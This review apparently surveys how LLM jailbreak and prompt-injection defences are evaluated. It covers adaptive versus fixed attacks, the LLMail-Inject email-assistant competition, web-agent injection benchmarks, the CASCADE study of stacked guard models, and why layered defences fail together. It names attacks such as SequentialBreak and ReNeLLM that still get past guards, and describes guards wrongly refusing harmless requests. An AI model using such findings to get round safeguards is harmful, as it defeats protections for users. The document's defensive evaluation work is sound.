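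Athalye and colleagues also list signs that a good result comes from a faulty test. For example, an attacker who may change a picture without limit should always succeed. If the success rate stays below 100%, the attack is not working properly, and its failures are not evidence that the defence works.

Adaptive testing then became the norm, but many researchers did it badly. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen more defences, all from papers that had tried to test against adaptive attackers. No single strategy would have worked on all thirteen, and the team concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated because each must be tailored to its defence. According to Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, even the small-change problem remains largely unsolved after a decade of work.

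### Five lessons for testing language models

Nasr and colleagues argue that researchers forgot all this when they turned to language models. In October 2025 they reported that most of 12 published defences failed against attackers who adapted to them. Their advice on evaluation will stay useful longer than their scores. They warn against using the scores to compare defences, because the tests differed between defences.

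They start from Auguste Kerckhoffs's nineteenth-century principle of cryptography, that a tester should assume the attacker knows how the defence works. If the attacker in a test lacks this knowledge, a good result may depend on a secret that will not last. Companies protect their products partly by keeping the details private. Rando and colleagues accept that such complex, opaque systems have helped to protect users, but object that outsiders cannot test them rigorously.

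Nasr and colleagues also advise against artificially capping the attacker's effort. Cryptography also assumes that attackers have limited computing power, but breaking a good cipher would take far more than current technology can supply. A defence that a cluster of rented processors can break in 24 hours lacks that margin. The researchers set out to test whether defences work, and deliberately did not study how hard they are to break. Many operators would like to know that as well, and some developers now measure it in hours of expert work.

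Human testers remain necessary. Nasr and colleagues ran an online competition with more than 500 participants and compared the results with an automated search on a selection of scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of cases and the people in 100%. The comparison favours the people, because one success by any participant was enough. Still, a tester using only the search would have passed some defences that people could break. The team advises researchers to spend time attacking their own defences by hand, and to release them in a form that others can easily attack.

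Automated scores need checking by hand, especially in adaptive tests. An attacker that searches for high scores may find outputs that the judge wrongly scores as harmful. The correction for judge errors described earlier assumes a stable false positive rate, which this kind of search can raise. Nasr and colleagues checked every attack manually.

A failed attempt to break a defence is evidence, but not proof, that the defence works. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) used an adaptive attacker that made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from systems with nine different defence configurations. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. One defence, which used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Those attacks were not independent random draws from everything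 an attacker might try, and the next attacker may try a different kind of attack. If they had been such draws, the true success rate would very probably be below 3/15,000, or 0.02%. The best reason to trust such a filter is that its rule is simple enough to inspect.

Nicholas Carlini co-wrote four of the papers behind this argument (Athalye et al., Tramèr et al., Rando et al. and Nasr et al.). But other teams have since measured the same gap, and a large public competition tested defences against hundreds of people, so the argument doesn't depend on one group of researchers.

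### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes that competition, which ran in two phases between December 2024 and April 2025. The 839 participants made 461,640 submissions, containing 208,095 unique attack samples.

Each participant played an outsider emailing someone who uses an AI email assistant, and tried to make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. To succeed, the participant's email had to reach the model, get past any detector, and lead the model to call the email tool with the right recipient and content. Participants knew how the defences worked and learned which of these steps each attempt had completed, but they could not see the model's answers. Failed attempts carried no penalty, and the best teams won money.

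The first phase combined four email scenarios, two models (Phi-3-medium and GPT-4o mini) and five defence set-ups, making 40 challenges. Four of the set-ups used one defence each. Spotlighting marks the untrusted text and tells the model not to obey it. A Microsoft text classifier and a language model acting as a judge each check for injections. TaskTracker checks for changes in a model's internal state after it reads the emails. The fifth set-up used all four defences together.

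About 3,000 of the 370,724 submissions in this phase succeeded, or less than 1%. That figure makes the defences look much stronger than they were, because it counts every failed attempt on the way to a working attack. Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also calculated the share of teams attempting each challenge that eventually solved it. The next table gives this share for GPT-4o mini in the scenario that the organisers intended to be the hardest, although teams succeeded least often in the one intended to be the easiest. The number of attempts is an average across scenarios and covers only teams that eventually succeeded. The false positives were counted among 1,000 real emails from the energy company Enron.

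| Defence | Teams that succeeded | Attempts before first success | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 60% | 89 | 0% |
| Spotlighting | 53% | – | – |
| TaskTracker | 44% | 159 | 4% |
| Judge model | 32% | 506 | 5% |
| All layers | 17% | – | 10% |

The combined layers did best, but they would have flagged one in ten genuine emails, which Abdelnabi and colleagues consider too many for real use. The averages for attempts hide very large differences between teams.

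The results also show a trade-off between avoiding detection and making the attack work. Only 4% of the submissions that no detector caught led the model to call the email tool, compared with 19% of those that a detector caught. An attack success rate for the model alone would therefore overstate the danger to the whole system.

For the second phase, the organisers strengthened several defences and blocked close copies of earlier attacks. This time nobody got past the full set of layers on GPT-4o mini. That is encouraging, but the second phase was shorter than the first and drew only a quarter as many submissions. The organisers also made all the changes at once, so it is unclear which ones helped.

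After the competition, its attacks became a fixed test set. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them on models that nobody had attacked during the competition. Meta SecAlign failed against 32% of the attacks, compared with less than 5% on older benchmarks. GPT-5 failed against 23%, compared with at most 0.2% on other agent benchmarks. A fixed set can therefore be difficult if many inventive people wrote it. WASP, by contrast, builds its 84 cases from two attack templates. But the competition's attacks are now public, so developers can train on them, and they all have much the same goal, which is to send an email.

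### Fixed and adaptive tests of web agents

In November 2026, Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, compared the two kinds of test directly. They attacked agents through 180 web pages, with three runs per page. In the fixed test, every defence faced the same pages. In the adaptive test, the attacker knew how the defence worked and had at most ten rounds to revise each page. The browser agent received screenshots and a list of the page's buttons and fields, while the computer agent received only screenshots. These are the attack success rates for four of the defences, with averages for all of them (11 on the browser agent and 10 on the computer agent):

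| Defence | Browser agent, fixed | Browser agent, adaptive | Computer agent, fixed | Computer agent, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.3% | – | 92.0% | – |
| SnapGuard | 15.9% | 80.6% | 24.3% | 78.3% |
| DeAction | 70.4% | 74.1% | 60.9% | 88.3% |
| ICD | 90.9% | 95.2% | 36.9% | 69.8% |
| WARD-2B | 87.0% | 92.0% | 91.5% | 96.1% |
| Average | 81.4% | 92.0% | 78.2% | 91.9% |

SnapGuard looked by far the best in the fixed test but lost most of its advantage within ten rounds. Most of the other defences had little advantage to lose, since the fixed attacks succeeded nearly as often against them as against an undefended agent.

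On pop-ups from VPI-Bench, an older fixed test, no attack on the browser agent succeeded against WARD-2B, SnapGuard or DeAction. On the new fixed pages, the success rates were 87.0%, 15.9% and 70.4% respectively. For WARD-2B and DeAction, most of the increase in attack success came from changing the fixed test, before any attacker adapted.

Zhang and colleagues then retrained WARD-2B on their own attack pages. The success rate of the fixed attacks fell to zero, but false alarms on harmless pop-ups rose from 1% to 77% for the browser agent.

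The agents in these tests used a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, and the adaptive results include no undefended agent for comparison. Zhang and colleagues point out that the adaptive rates are not upper limits, because an attacker with more than ten rounds might do better.

### The case for fixed tests

Fixed tests are easy to run and repeat. A developer can run one after every change to a system to see whether an old weakness has returned, and two teams can compare their defences without hiring the same attackers. Testing with humans lacks these advantages. *AutoDojo* objects that the attacks in Nasr and colleagues' study are neither reproducible nor scalable because they often needed a person's help.

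Unlimited attackers also make defences hard to rank. Rando and colleagues point out that the limit on how much an attacker could change an image gave everyone the same problem to solve, whereas text has no natural equivalent. If attackers eventually break two defences, the attack success rate is 100% for both, even if one took a hundred times as much work to break. Researchers can make defences easier to rank by fixing the attacker's budget, but the ranking may then depend on the budget they choose.

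Most real attackers also seem far less capable than the ones in these studies. SecurityWeek reports that Google researchers searched public web pages for prompt injections and found mostly unsophisticated ones, with no significant use of the advanced attacks that security researchers published in 2025. A paper on network security, *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), quotes a similar view: "Real attackers don't compute gradients." Nasr and colleagues regard filters as useful against opportunistic attacks, though not as a complete defence.

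This is a good argument for deploying imperfect defences, but a weaker one for testing them only with old attacks. The search would not have found injections emailed to a chosen victim, and Google left social media for a later study. Malicious attempts rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Adapting an attack has also become easier, since *AutoDojo* needed only six rounds and a commercial language model.

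In *RobustBench*, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) found a workable compromise for image classifiers by fixing the attack procedure instead of the attacks. They use the same four automated methods to search for new adversarial examples against each classifier, and rank more than 120 results in a public table. The table also has a column for the worst result that anyone has obtained by other means. To keep the ranking reliable, they excluded types of defence that need specially designed attacks. *AutoDojo* brings a similar procedure to prompt injection.

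### What each kind of test can show

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) distinguishes attacks held back from the defence's developers, which test whether it generalises, from new attacks made in response to it. Along with old attacks and human testers, this gives four kinds of test:

| Test | What a high success rate shows | What a low success rate shows |
|---|---|---|
| Published attacks | The defence fails against attacks that anyone can copy | It stops these attacks, and perhaps close variants |
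| Fixed attacks that the developers have not seen | The defence does not generalise well | It generalises to other attacks from the same source |
| Automated adaptive search | An attacker with this knowledge and budget can get through | This search found no reliable way through within its budget |
| Skilled people who know the defence | Determined attackers can get through | These people found no reliable way through in the time they had |

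The search in an adaptive test may miss an attack that already exists, so the test does not replace a static one. In a small preliminary experiment, *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that fixed attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and adaptive attacks 2.6% of the time against a defence that works outside the model. An adaptive attacker could also have used the fixed attacks, so 2.6% cannot be the worst case. It is safer to plan around the highest rate from any test, and to publish that rate with what the attacker knew and how many queries they were allowed.

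## CASCADE: a test of defences in combination

Luo and Han designed CASCADE, a procedure that helps developers decide which defences to combine and whether each is worth adding. They applied it to 19 jailbreak attacks and 15 defences. Their strongest recommended combination cut attack success by an average of 97.4% on two older models.

### Earlier comparisons of single defences

Most earlier studies tested defences one at a time. *A Comprehensive Study of Jailbreak Attack versus Defense for Large Language Models* (2024) tested nine attacks against seven defences. *Comprehensive Assessment of Jailbreak Attacks Against LLMs* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2024), an early version of the JailbreakRadar study, found that none of eight defences completely stopped its 17 attacks. *TeleAI-Safety* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) assembled 19 attacks, 29 defences and 19 judging methods, and tested 14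 models.

*PandaGuard* covers the most models, 49. It tests nine of the 12 defences in its software, one at a time, against 19 attacks. It uses the same 100 harmful goals as Luo and Han, and counts an attack as successful only when the judge gives the answer the maximum score of 10. The defences typically cut success rates by a third to a half.

No defence was best on every measure. Self-checking by a model stopped many attacks but made ordinary answers noticeably worse. A perplexity filter barely affected those answers but stopped fewer attacks. Defences such as SmoothLLM used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some defences lowered AlpacaEval scores by up to 25%. The researchers considered paraphrasing a practical compromise.

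PandaGuard's reductions are much smaller than CASCADE's, but PandaGuard's list of defences includes no guard model trained to recognise harmful text, and guard models produced most of the reductions in CASCADE.

Luo and Han believe theirs is the first systematic study of combinations of defences within and across stages. Others had tried combinations on a smaller scale. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) lists several, including systems that merge the verdicts of different classifiers. Long, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Jailbreak Defenses Work and Ensemble?*, tested 15 combinations on models that read images as well as text.

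### Threat model and query budgets

CASCADE's attacker is direct, black-box and single-turn. "Direct" means that the attacker is the user, so the study does not cover instructions planted in emails or web pages. "Black-box" means that the attacker sees only the model's written answers. "Single-turn" means that each attempt is one message in a new conversation, though the attacker may start again. Some attacks use prompts that researchers had optimised on other models, using full access to those models' weights. These attacks still fit the threat model, because anyone can copy a finished prompt.

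Luo and Han chose this attacker because a technique that works under tight restrictions also works under looser ones. However, a defence that stops a restricted attacker may still fail against one with fewer restrictions.

They sorted the attacks into five groups and gave every attack in a group the same query budget per goal:

- 15 queries for prompts optimised on other models
- 5 for prompts that dictate the style of the answer
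- 5 for prompts that give the model a persona
- 36 for disguised requests
- 80 for prompts that another language model writes

An attack with more variants repeats each one less often. With 36 queries, an attack with three variants tries each 12 times, and one with nine variants tries each 4 times. The success rate within the budget is

$$\text{ASR}_{@\text{max\_q}} = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{d \in D}\max_{n,v} I(Q_{d,n,v}),$$

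where $Q_{d,n,v}$ is the $n$-th attempt at goal $d$ with variant $v$, and $D$ and $I$ are again the set of goals and the judge's verdict. A goal counts as achieved if any attempt with any variant worked.

The shared budget prevents the kind of unequal comparison that Chouldechova and colleagues criticised, but only within a group. On Vicuna, an open model from 2023, plain harmful requests achieved 58% of the goals within 5 attempts and 98% within 80. On GPT-4o, the figures were 7% and 11%.

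### The four selection steps

Testing every attack against every combination of defences would have cost too much, so Luo and Han narrowed the field in four steps:

1. They ran all 19 attacks on six undefended models and kept the most effective ones from each group.
2. They measured how each defence, and each combination within a stage, affected ordinary answers. They kept the four best for each number of defences.
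3. They ran the chosen attacks against the surviving defences, with the same budgets as before, and picked the best options at each stage for security, utility and memory use.
4. They combined these options across stages, filtered the combinations by utility again, and attacked the survivors.

The first step left five attacks. The last column of this table shows how often plain requests succeeded with the same budget.

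| Attack | Group | Queries per goal | Average success on six models | Plain requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive | Optimised on other models | 15 | 59.2% | 30.0% |
| DSN | Optimised on other models | 15 | 54.8% | 30.0% |
| Refusal suppression | Answer style | 5 | 49.5% | 22.7% |
| SequentialBreak | Disguise | 36 | 92.5% | 34.3% |
| ReNeLLM | Written by a model | 80 | 76.2% | 36.8% |

Luo and Han dropped the persona attacks because these did worse than plain requests on GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. This was probably because developers had trained those models to resist well-known personas.

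In the second step, the researchers considered a fixed limit, such as a 10% loss of utility, but could not justify any particular number because AlpacaEval measures quality only relative to another model. They ranked the defences instead, which avoids that problem but always eliminates at least one. This step removed four of the 15 defences, including SmoothLLM and OpenAI's moderation service, before they were tested against any attacks, so the security results cover only 11.

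### Single defences, pairs and triples

For the third step, Luo and Han attacked Vicuna and GPT-3.5, two old models on which the attacks usually succeed, so that differences between defences would be visible. They measured utility on three newer models, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o. The reductions below are relative and averaged over the five attacks on the two old models. When several guards work at the same stage, any one of them can block.

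| Stage | Defences | Reduction in attack success | Utility change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 | 54.0% | −0.8% |
| Input guard | WildGuard | 79.9% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | Prompt Guard 2 and WildGuard | 86.7% | −9.6% |
| Input guard | The same two and gpt-oss-safeguard | 94.2% | −9.9% |
| Input guard | The same three and a perplexity filter | 95.4% | −11.5% |
| Input modification | Safety reminder | 18.1% | −6.7% |
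| Input modification | Examples of refusals, then reminder | 30.5% | −13.9% |
| Output guard | WildGuard | 70.8% | −6.8% |
| Output guard | Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard | 83.7% | −7.4% |
| Output guard | The same two and GuardReasoner | 86.7% | −8.9% |
| Output guard | The same three and XGuard | 87.6% | −9.1% |

Two guards beat the best single guard at both stages and three beat two, but the fourth added only about one point.

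No single defence worked well against every attack. The perplexity filter cut DSN's success on Vicuna from 93% to 1%, because DSN adds strange strings of text, but it had no effect on the Adaptive attack, which still succeeded on every goal. Prompt Guard 2 stopped the Adaptive attack completely but did nothing against ReNeLLM.

The detailed results also give a good reason to guard both input and output. With all three input guards, SequentialBreak achieved only 6–7% of the goals, but ReNeLLM achieved 16–26%. With all three output guards, ReNeLLM fell to 2–4%, while SequentialBreak still achieved just over half. In the fourth step, a pair of input guards cut attack success by 82.3%, and adding a pair of output guards increased the reduction to 94.6%.

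*GuardrailAgent* (2026) reports a smaller benefit from a second check. Llama Guard 4, used as an input guard, missed 40.8% of jailbreaks that had worked against an undefended model. When it then checked the output, it caught only 13.7% of the ones it had missed. One likely reason is that the same model made both checks, whereas the two pairs in CASCADE had no guard in common.

Changing the prompt alone achieved little. The reminder cut DSN's success from 94% to 3% on GPT-3.5 but only from 93% to 59% on Vicuna, and it had almost no effect on ReNeLLM on either model. Putting the reminder before the examples of refusals gave a reduction of 21.9%, compared with 30.5% when it came after them.

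Long and colleagues found much the same when they stacked reminders on the image-reading model LLaVA-1.5-7B. One reminder stopped 12% of the harmful requests, a set of examples stopped 15%, and both together stopped 18%. They think such methods mainly make a model more likely to refuse any request, without helping it tell harmful requests from harmless ones. Mixing types of defence worked better. Safety fine-tuning alone stopped 20%, and adding the examples raised that to 60%.

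This weak result applies to methods that add text to a request. Methods that rewrite the request, such as paraphrasing, were among the strongest in PandaGuard, but CASCADE tested none of them against attacks.

### The three recommended stacks

Luo and Han recommend three stacks for different priorities:

| Priority | Input guards | Input modification | Output guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | Safety reminder | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard, GuardReasoner |
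| Utility | Prompt Guard 2, gpt-oss-safeguard | None | Llama Guard 3, WildGuard |
| Efficiency | Prompt Guard 2, WildGuard | None | None |

The next table gives their results. Model size is the total number of parameters in the defences, and delay is the average extra time per answer. The last column, taken from the detailed results, gives the highest success rate of any attack against the stack on either old model.

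| Priority | Reduction in attack success | Utility change | Model size | Delay | Best remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 97.4% | −9.2% | 43.1 billion | +2.16 s | 7% |
| Utility | 94.6% | −7.8% | 35.1 billion | +0.48 s | 20% |
| Efficiency | 86.7% | −9.6% | 7.1 billion | −0.02 s | 57% |

An operator choosing a stack could check memory first, because a stack that doesn't fit in the available memory can't be used. At two bytes per parameter, the security stack needs about 86 gigabytes and the efficiency stack about 14, in addition to what the target model needs.

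The stack's two-second delay may be tolerable in a research tool but annoying in a chat. Nearly all of it comes from GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. The same stack without GuardReasoner cut attack success by 96.7% with practically no delay.

The efficiency stack's small negative delay could come from its input guard. *SoK* points out that a guard can save time because the target model writes nothing when a request is blocked. But Luo and Han timed ordinary, harmless requests, so any time saved this way came from refusing requests that should have been answered. The difference of 0.02 seconds may also be noise.

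For security, the last column matters more than the average, because an attacker who tries all five methods will settle on the one that works. Against the efficiency stack, ReNeLLM achieved 43% of the goals on Vicuna and 57% on GPT-3.5. That stack might suit a shop's chatbot, where a successful jailbreak is mostly embarrassing, but it would be a poor choice for a system that could give useful help with a weapon.

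Small differences between the stacks mean little. Adding GuardReasoner to one stack reduced the utility loss from 10.2% to 9.2%, even though a guard that can only block answers cannot improve them. Similarly, Prompt Guard 2 alone stopped every Adaptive attack, yet the utility stack, which includes it, let 3% through. The utility stack's 1.4-point advantage in utility over the security stack could therefore be partly chance.

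### Results on newer models

Luo and Han chose the stacks using results from Vicuna and GPT-3.5, then reported their performance on the same two models, which tends to overstate how well the top stacks perform. They therefore repeated the test on GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with HarmBench's 200 goals, only 13.5% of which overlap with the original goals. They also measured the false positive rate on XSTest and found that it was zero for both models without a defence.

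| Model | Stack | Reduction in attack success | Utility change | False positive rate | Best remaining attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | Security | 100.0% | +1.4% | 7.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Utility | 92.3% | −1.9% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | Efficiency | 90.4% | −6.3% | 1.2% | 21.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Security | 96.3% | −0.5% | 8.0% | 16.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Utility | 96.1% | −2.5% | 7.2% | 13.0% |
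| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Efficiency | 84.8% | −10.1% | 1.2% | 57.0% |

The reductions held up well, which is the study's best evidence that the recommendations apply beyond two old models. But on Gemini, the security stack was barely more secure than the utility stack, and SequentialBreak got through all three stacks at least 13% of the time.

On GPT-5.4-mini, far fewer attacks succeeded against the utility stack than against the efficiency stack, although their averages are close, at 92.3% and 90.4%. Across the five attacks, 281 of 1,000 combinations of attack and goal succeeded against the undefended model. Of these, 3 still succeeded against the utility stack and 44 against the efficiency stack. The averages are close because each attack counts equally, however rarely it succeeded against the undefended model. DSN achieved only 4 of the 200 goals on that model, so the one goal it still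 achieved against the utility stack counts as a quarter of its successes and lowers the stack's average by five points.

### Why the two utility measures disagree

On Gemini, the three stacks rank in opposite orders on AlpacaEval and XSTest. The security stack has the best AlpacaEval result but the most false positives on XSTest, and the reverse is true of the efficiency stack.

The judge model in AlpacaEval tends to prefer long answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a correction. As *RainbowPO* (2024) explains, it fits a logistic regression that predicts the judge's preference from the model, the instruction and the difference in length. The corrected score is the predicted win rate with the length term set to zero:

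$$\text{WinRate}(m,b) = 100\cdot\mathbb{E}_x\big[\sigma(Q_{m,b} + 0 + D_{m,b,x})\big].$$

Here $Q_{m,b}$ is the difference in quality between model $m$ and reference $b$, $D_{m,b,x}$ reflects the difficulty of instruction $x$, and $\sigma$ turns the sum into a probability. The correction raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and one based on people's votes from 0.93 to 0.98, but length still has some effect. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), researchers moved one model's corrected score between 23% and 29% by asking for shorter or longer answers. A defence that changes answer length could shift its score in the same way.

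*XSTest* (2023) attributes needless refusals, such as refusing to explain how to blow up a balloon, to models overreacting to particular words. Ordinary instructions seldom contain such words, so a defence can refuse many XSTest questions and hardly affect AlpacaEval results. This probably explains the security stack's results. It blocked 19 or 20 of the 250 harmless prompts, while its reminder may have made other answers clearer, as Luo and Han suggest for GPT-5.4-mini.

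The efficiency stack's results are harder to explain. The stack consists only of input guards, which either block a request or pass it on unchanged. It blocked only 3 of the 250 XSTest prompts, yet Gemini's AlpacaEval score fell from 81.2 to 73.0. The simplest explanation is that the guards blocked many everyday instructions, perhaps close to one in ten. WildGuard is the more likely cause, since Prompt Guard 2 had almost no effect on utility in the earlier tests. The length correction may also have handled very short refusals badly. Luo and Han do not discuss this result, and an operator should check the stack on real traffic before trusting the 1.2% block rate from XSTest.

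*SoK* offers a partial explanation. On OR-Bench, another set of harmless requests that sound harmful, WildGuard wrongly blocked more than 10% when it was given only the request, but fewer than 5% when it was also given the answer. The security and utility stacks use WildGuard on outputs, where it is given the answer as well as the request.

A combination of defences can keep the faults of its components. In *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), combining two published defences for image-reading models cut attack success to 30%, the best result in the study. The combination also refused 84% of harmless requests, about as many as one of the two defences refused on its own.

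### How far the results extend

The most serious limit is that Luo and Han chose their five attacks for their success against undefended models. An attack that does poorly on an undefended model but gets past a particular guard would have dropped out in the first step, and none of the attackers adapted their methods to the defences. Luo and Han considered choosing attacks against each defence instead, but thought this would look like cherry-picking. Their method is reasonable for comparing defences, but it makes CASCADE a static test, so the 97.4% result applies to these five attacks and is little guide to how the defences would fare against an attacker who knows which guards are running.

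An input guard that reads only the request gives the same result whichever model it protects, so the age of the main target models matters less for these guards. A better-trained model should, however, refuse more of the requests that the guard misses.

In pilot runs, attacks on leading commercial models succeeded so rarely that there was almost nothing for a defence to reduce. If one attack in a hundred works without a defence and none works with it, the reduction is 100%, but it rests on a single case. Providers may also tighten their filters on accounts that repeatedly send harmful requests, which makes the results hard to reproduce. It is therefore unknown whether these stacks would add much protection to such models.

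CASCADE has no multi-turn attacks, and other evidence on these is discouraging. *SoK* tested X-Teaming, in which several cooperating models plan a conversation and adapt it as they go. On Llama 3 8B, the attack succeeded 91% of the time without a guardrail and 91–96% with WildGuard, GuardReasoner, or older versions of Prompt Guard and Llama Guard. Guards from these families make up most of the recommended stacks. *SoK* tested them only singly, so a full stack might do better, but CASCADE does not show that it would.

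The judge's errors may have made the reductions look somewhat larger than they were. Luo and Han compared four judges with their own labels and chose the HarmBench judge, which matched those labels on 82% of the undefended answers and 90% of the defended ones. They deliberately included many doubtful cases, so the judge's accuracy on ordinary answers should be higher. Still, with up to 80 answers per goal, it has many chances to mark a failed attack as a success. A guard replaces the answer with a standard refusal, which the judge is unlikely to misread, so some of the successes that disappeared when guards were added may have been false alarms.

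Luo and Han also chose the best defences at each stage before combining the stages, which would find the best stack only if the stages did not affect one another. Their results suggest that the stages do interact. The reminder had almost no effect on either SequentialBreak or ReNeLLM when they tested it alone. When they added it between the two input guards and the three output guards, SequentialBreak's success rate on Vicuna fell from 19% to 5%, but ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 5%. On GPT-3.5, SequentialBreak's rate fell from 15% to 6% and ReNeLLM's rose from 1% to 7%. They acknowledge that two defences that look mediocre separately might work well together, and their procedure would have discarded such a pair before trying it.

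## Whether layers of defence fail together

Luo and Han's best combination of defences stopped far more attacks than any of its layers did alone. Adding another layer helps less if it misses the same attacks as the existing layers.

A layer's miss rate is the share of attacks it lets through. If layers A and B fail independently, the probability that both miss an attack is the product of their miss rates:

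$$p_{AB} = p_A \times p_B.$$

Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks would together miss only 1% if they failed independently. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, extend this to ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all ten would fail together once in ten billion times. If the safeguards always failed on the same occasions, all ten would fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them would add no protection.

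### How difficulty alone links failures

Suppose a tester runs 1,000 attacks, of which 200 are hard to recognise. Layers A and B each miss half of the hard attacks and none of the others. On any particular hard attack, whether A misses it has no bearing on whether B does. The results would be:

| | B misses | B stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A misses | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| A stops | 50 | 850 | 900 |
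| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Each layer misses 10% of the attacks. Together they miss 5%, five times as many as multiplication predicts.

The phi correlation measures how strongly two yes-or-no results go together. It is 0 if the layers fail independently, 1 if they always fail on the same attacks, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. Here it is

$$\phi = \frac{p_{AB}-p_A p_B}{\sqrt{p_A(1-p_A)\,p_B(1-p_B)}} = \frac{0.05-0.01}{0.09} \approx 0.44.$$

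The two layers may have nothing in common. Different companies could have built them on different principles, and the correlation would still be 0.44, because it comes entirely from mixing easy attacks with hard ones. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed in 1985 that differences in difficulty are enough to make separately written programs fail together. Let $m$ be the chance that a layer misses a given attack. If $m$ is the same for both layers and they otherwise fail independently, then

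$$p_{AB} = E[m^2] = (E[m])^2 + \text{Var}(m).$$

In the example, this is 0.01 + 0.04. The variance is positive whenever some attacks are harder to block than others, so two layers for which the same attacks are hard to block always do worse than the product rule predicts.

Extra layers still help. Ten layers like A and B would all miss about one attack in 5,000, which is far less than the 5% that get past two layers but far more than the one in ten billion predicted by the product rule. If the two layers found different attacks hard, they could do better than the product rule. For example, if B had missed half of a separate group of 200 attacks, none would have got past both layers.

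Phi also depends on which attacks people send, so a low value does not by itself show that the layers work well together. An attacker who used only the 200 hard attacks would get past each layer half the time and past both a quarter of the time. Phi would then be 0, although the attacker would succeed five times as often as before.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

Software engineers relied on the same assumption in N-version programming. Several people separately write the same program from one specification, a computer runs all the versions, and the majority answer is used. The method improves reliability as much as its designers hoped only if the versions fail independently.

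Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, used 27 versions of a program to test whether versions fail independently. Each version went through a million automated tests, according to Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990), in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment*, describe the versions as individually extremely reliable, but more than one version failed on the same input substantially more often than independence would predict. Knight and Leveson concluded that, for the program they studied, the assumption of independence "does not hold".

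Proponents of N-version programming objected to the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson point out that they had examined only one aspect of the method, whether failures are statistically independent. Versions that sometimes fail together can still outperform a single version. Cost was the other main obstacle, and according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have begun experimenting with multiple versions again because language models write them so cheaply.

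Like the reactor analogy, the comparison with jailbreak defences is imperfect, because a program's inputs are not chosen to find weak points, as an attacker's are.

### CASCADE's guards and the product rule

Luo and Han tested pairs of guards as well as single ones, so their results offer a rough check of the product rule. As output guards on two old models, Llama Guard 3 cut attack success by an average of 67.0% and WildGuard by 70.8%. If the remaining shares multiplied, the pair would leave

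$$0.330 \times 0.292 \approx 0.096$$

of the original success, a reduction of about 90%. The pair actually achieved 83.7%, leaving 16.3%.

Some of the five attacks behind these averages are much harder to block than others. On both models, SequentialBreak kept 97% of its success against Llama Guard 3 and at least 60% against WildGuard, while refusal suppression kept less than 10% against either. Multiplying the shares of success that remain under each guard, separately for each attack and model, and then averaging gives a predicted reduction of 83.6%, almost exactly what Luo and Han measured. The shortfall from 90% therefore comes from averaging over easy and hard attacks, as in the invented example.

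This close match does not show that the two guards fail independently, because errors in opposite directions cancel out. On Vicuna, for instance, the product rule predicts that the Adaptive attack achieves one or two goals against the pair and ReNeLLM about 16, but the actual numbers were 4 and 11.

The query budgets also allow up to 80 attempts per goal, so one attempt might get past Llama Guard 3 and another past WildGuard without any attempt getting past both. Measuring the correlation would require both guards' verdicts on every attempt, so the averages can only illustrate the problem.

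One pair of input guards did better than the product rule predicts. A perplexity filter alone reduced attack success by 19.2% and Prompt Guard 2 alone by 54.0%, so under the product rule the two together should reduce it by 62.8%. They reduced it by 69.6%, because each stopped attacks that the other missed.

Xin and colleagues found that nearly every jailbreak technique they tested could be detected by at least one safety filter, which gives some reason to expect more such cases. However, an operator who ran all the filters would also get false positives from each of them.

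### Seven defences around one model

In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, published in August 2026, Alotaibi and Ahmed measured the correlation between defences directly. They put seven defences around Vicuna-7B, one at a time, and attacked each with an automated search that took the defence into account. They ran the search three times on the 100 JailbreakBench goals, with these average results:

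| Defence | How it works | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 74% |
| Refusal reminder | Adds safety instructions to the system prompt | 75% |
| Early probe | Reads the model's internal state at an early stage | 75% |
| Odd-token test | Looks for unusual text, without using a model | 74% |
| Middle probe | Reads the internal state halfway through | 73% |
| Perplexity filter | Looks for improbable stretches of text | 72% |
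| Voting over altered copies | Works like SmoothLLM | 65% |
| Guard model | Classifies requests and answers | 3% |

Only the guard model made a large difference. Searches against a defended model started with prompts already tried on the undefended one, so the two rates of 75% do not mean that those defences helped the attacker.

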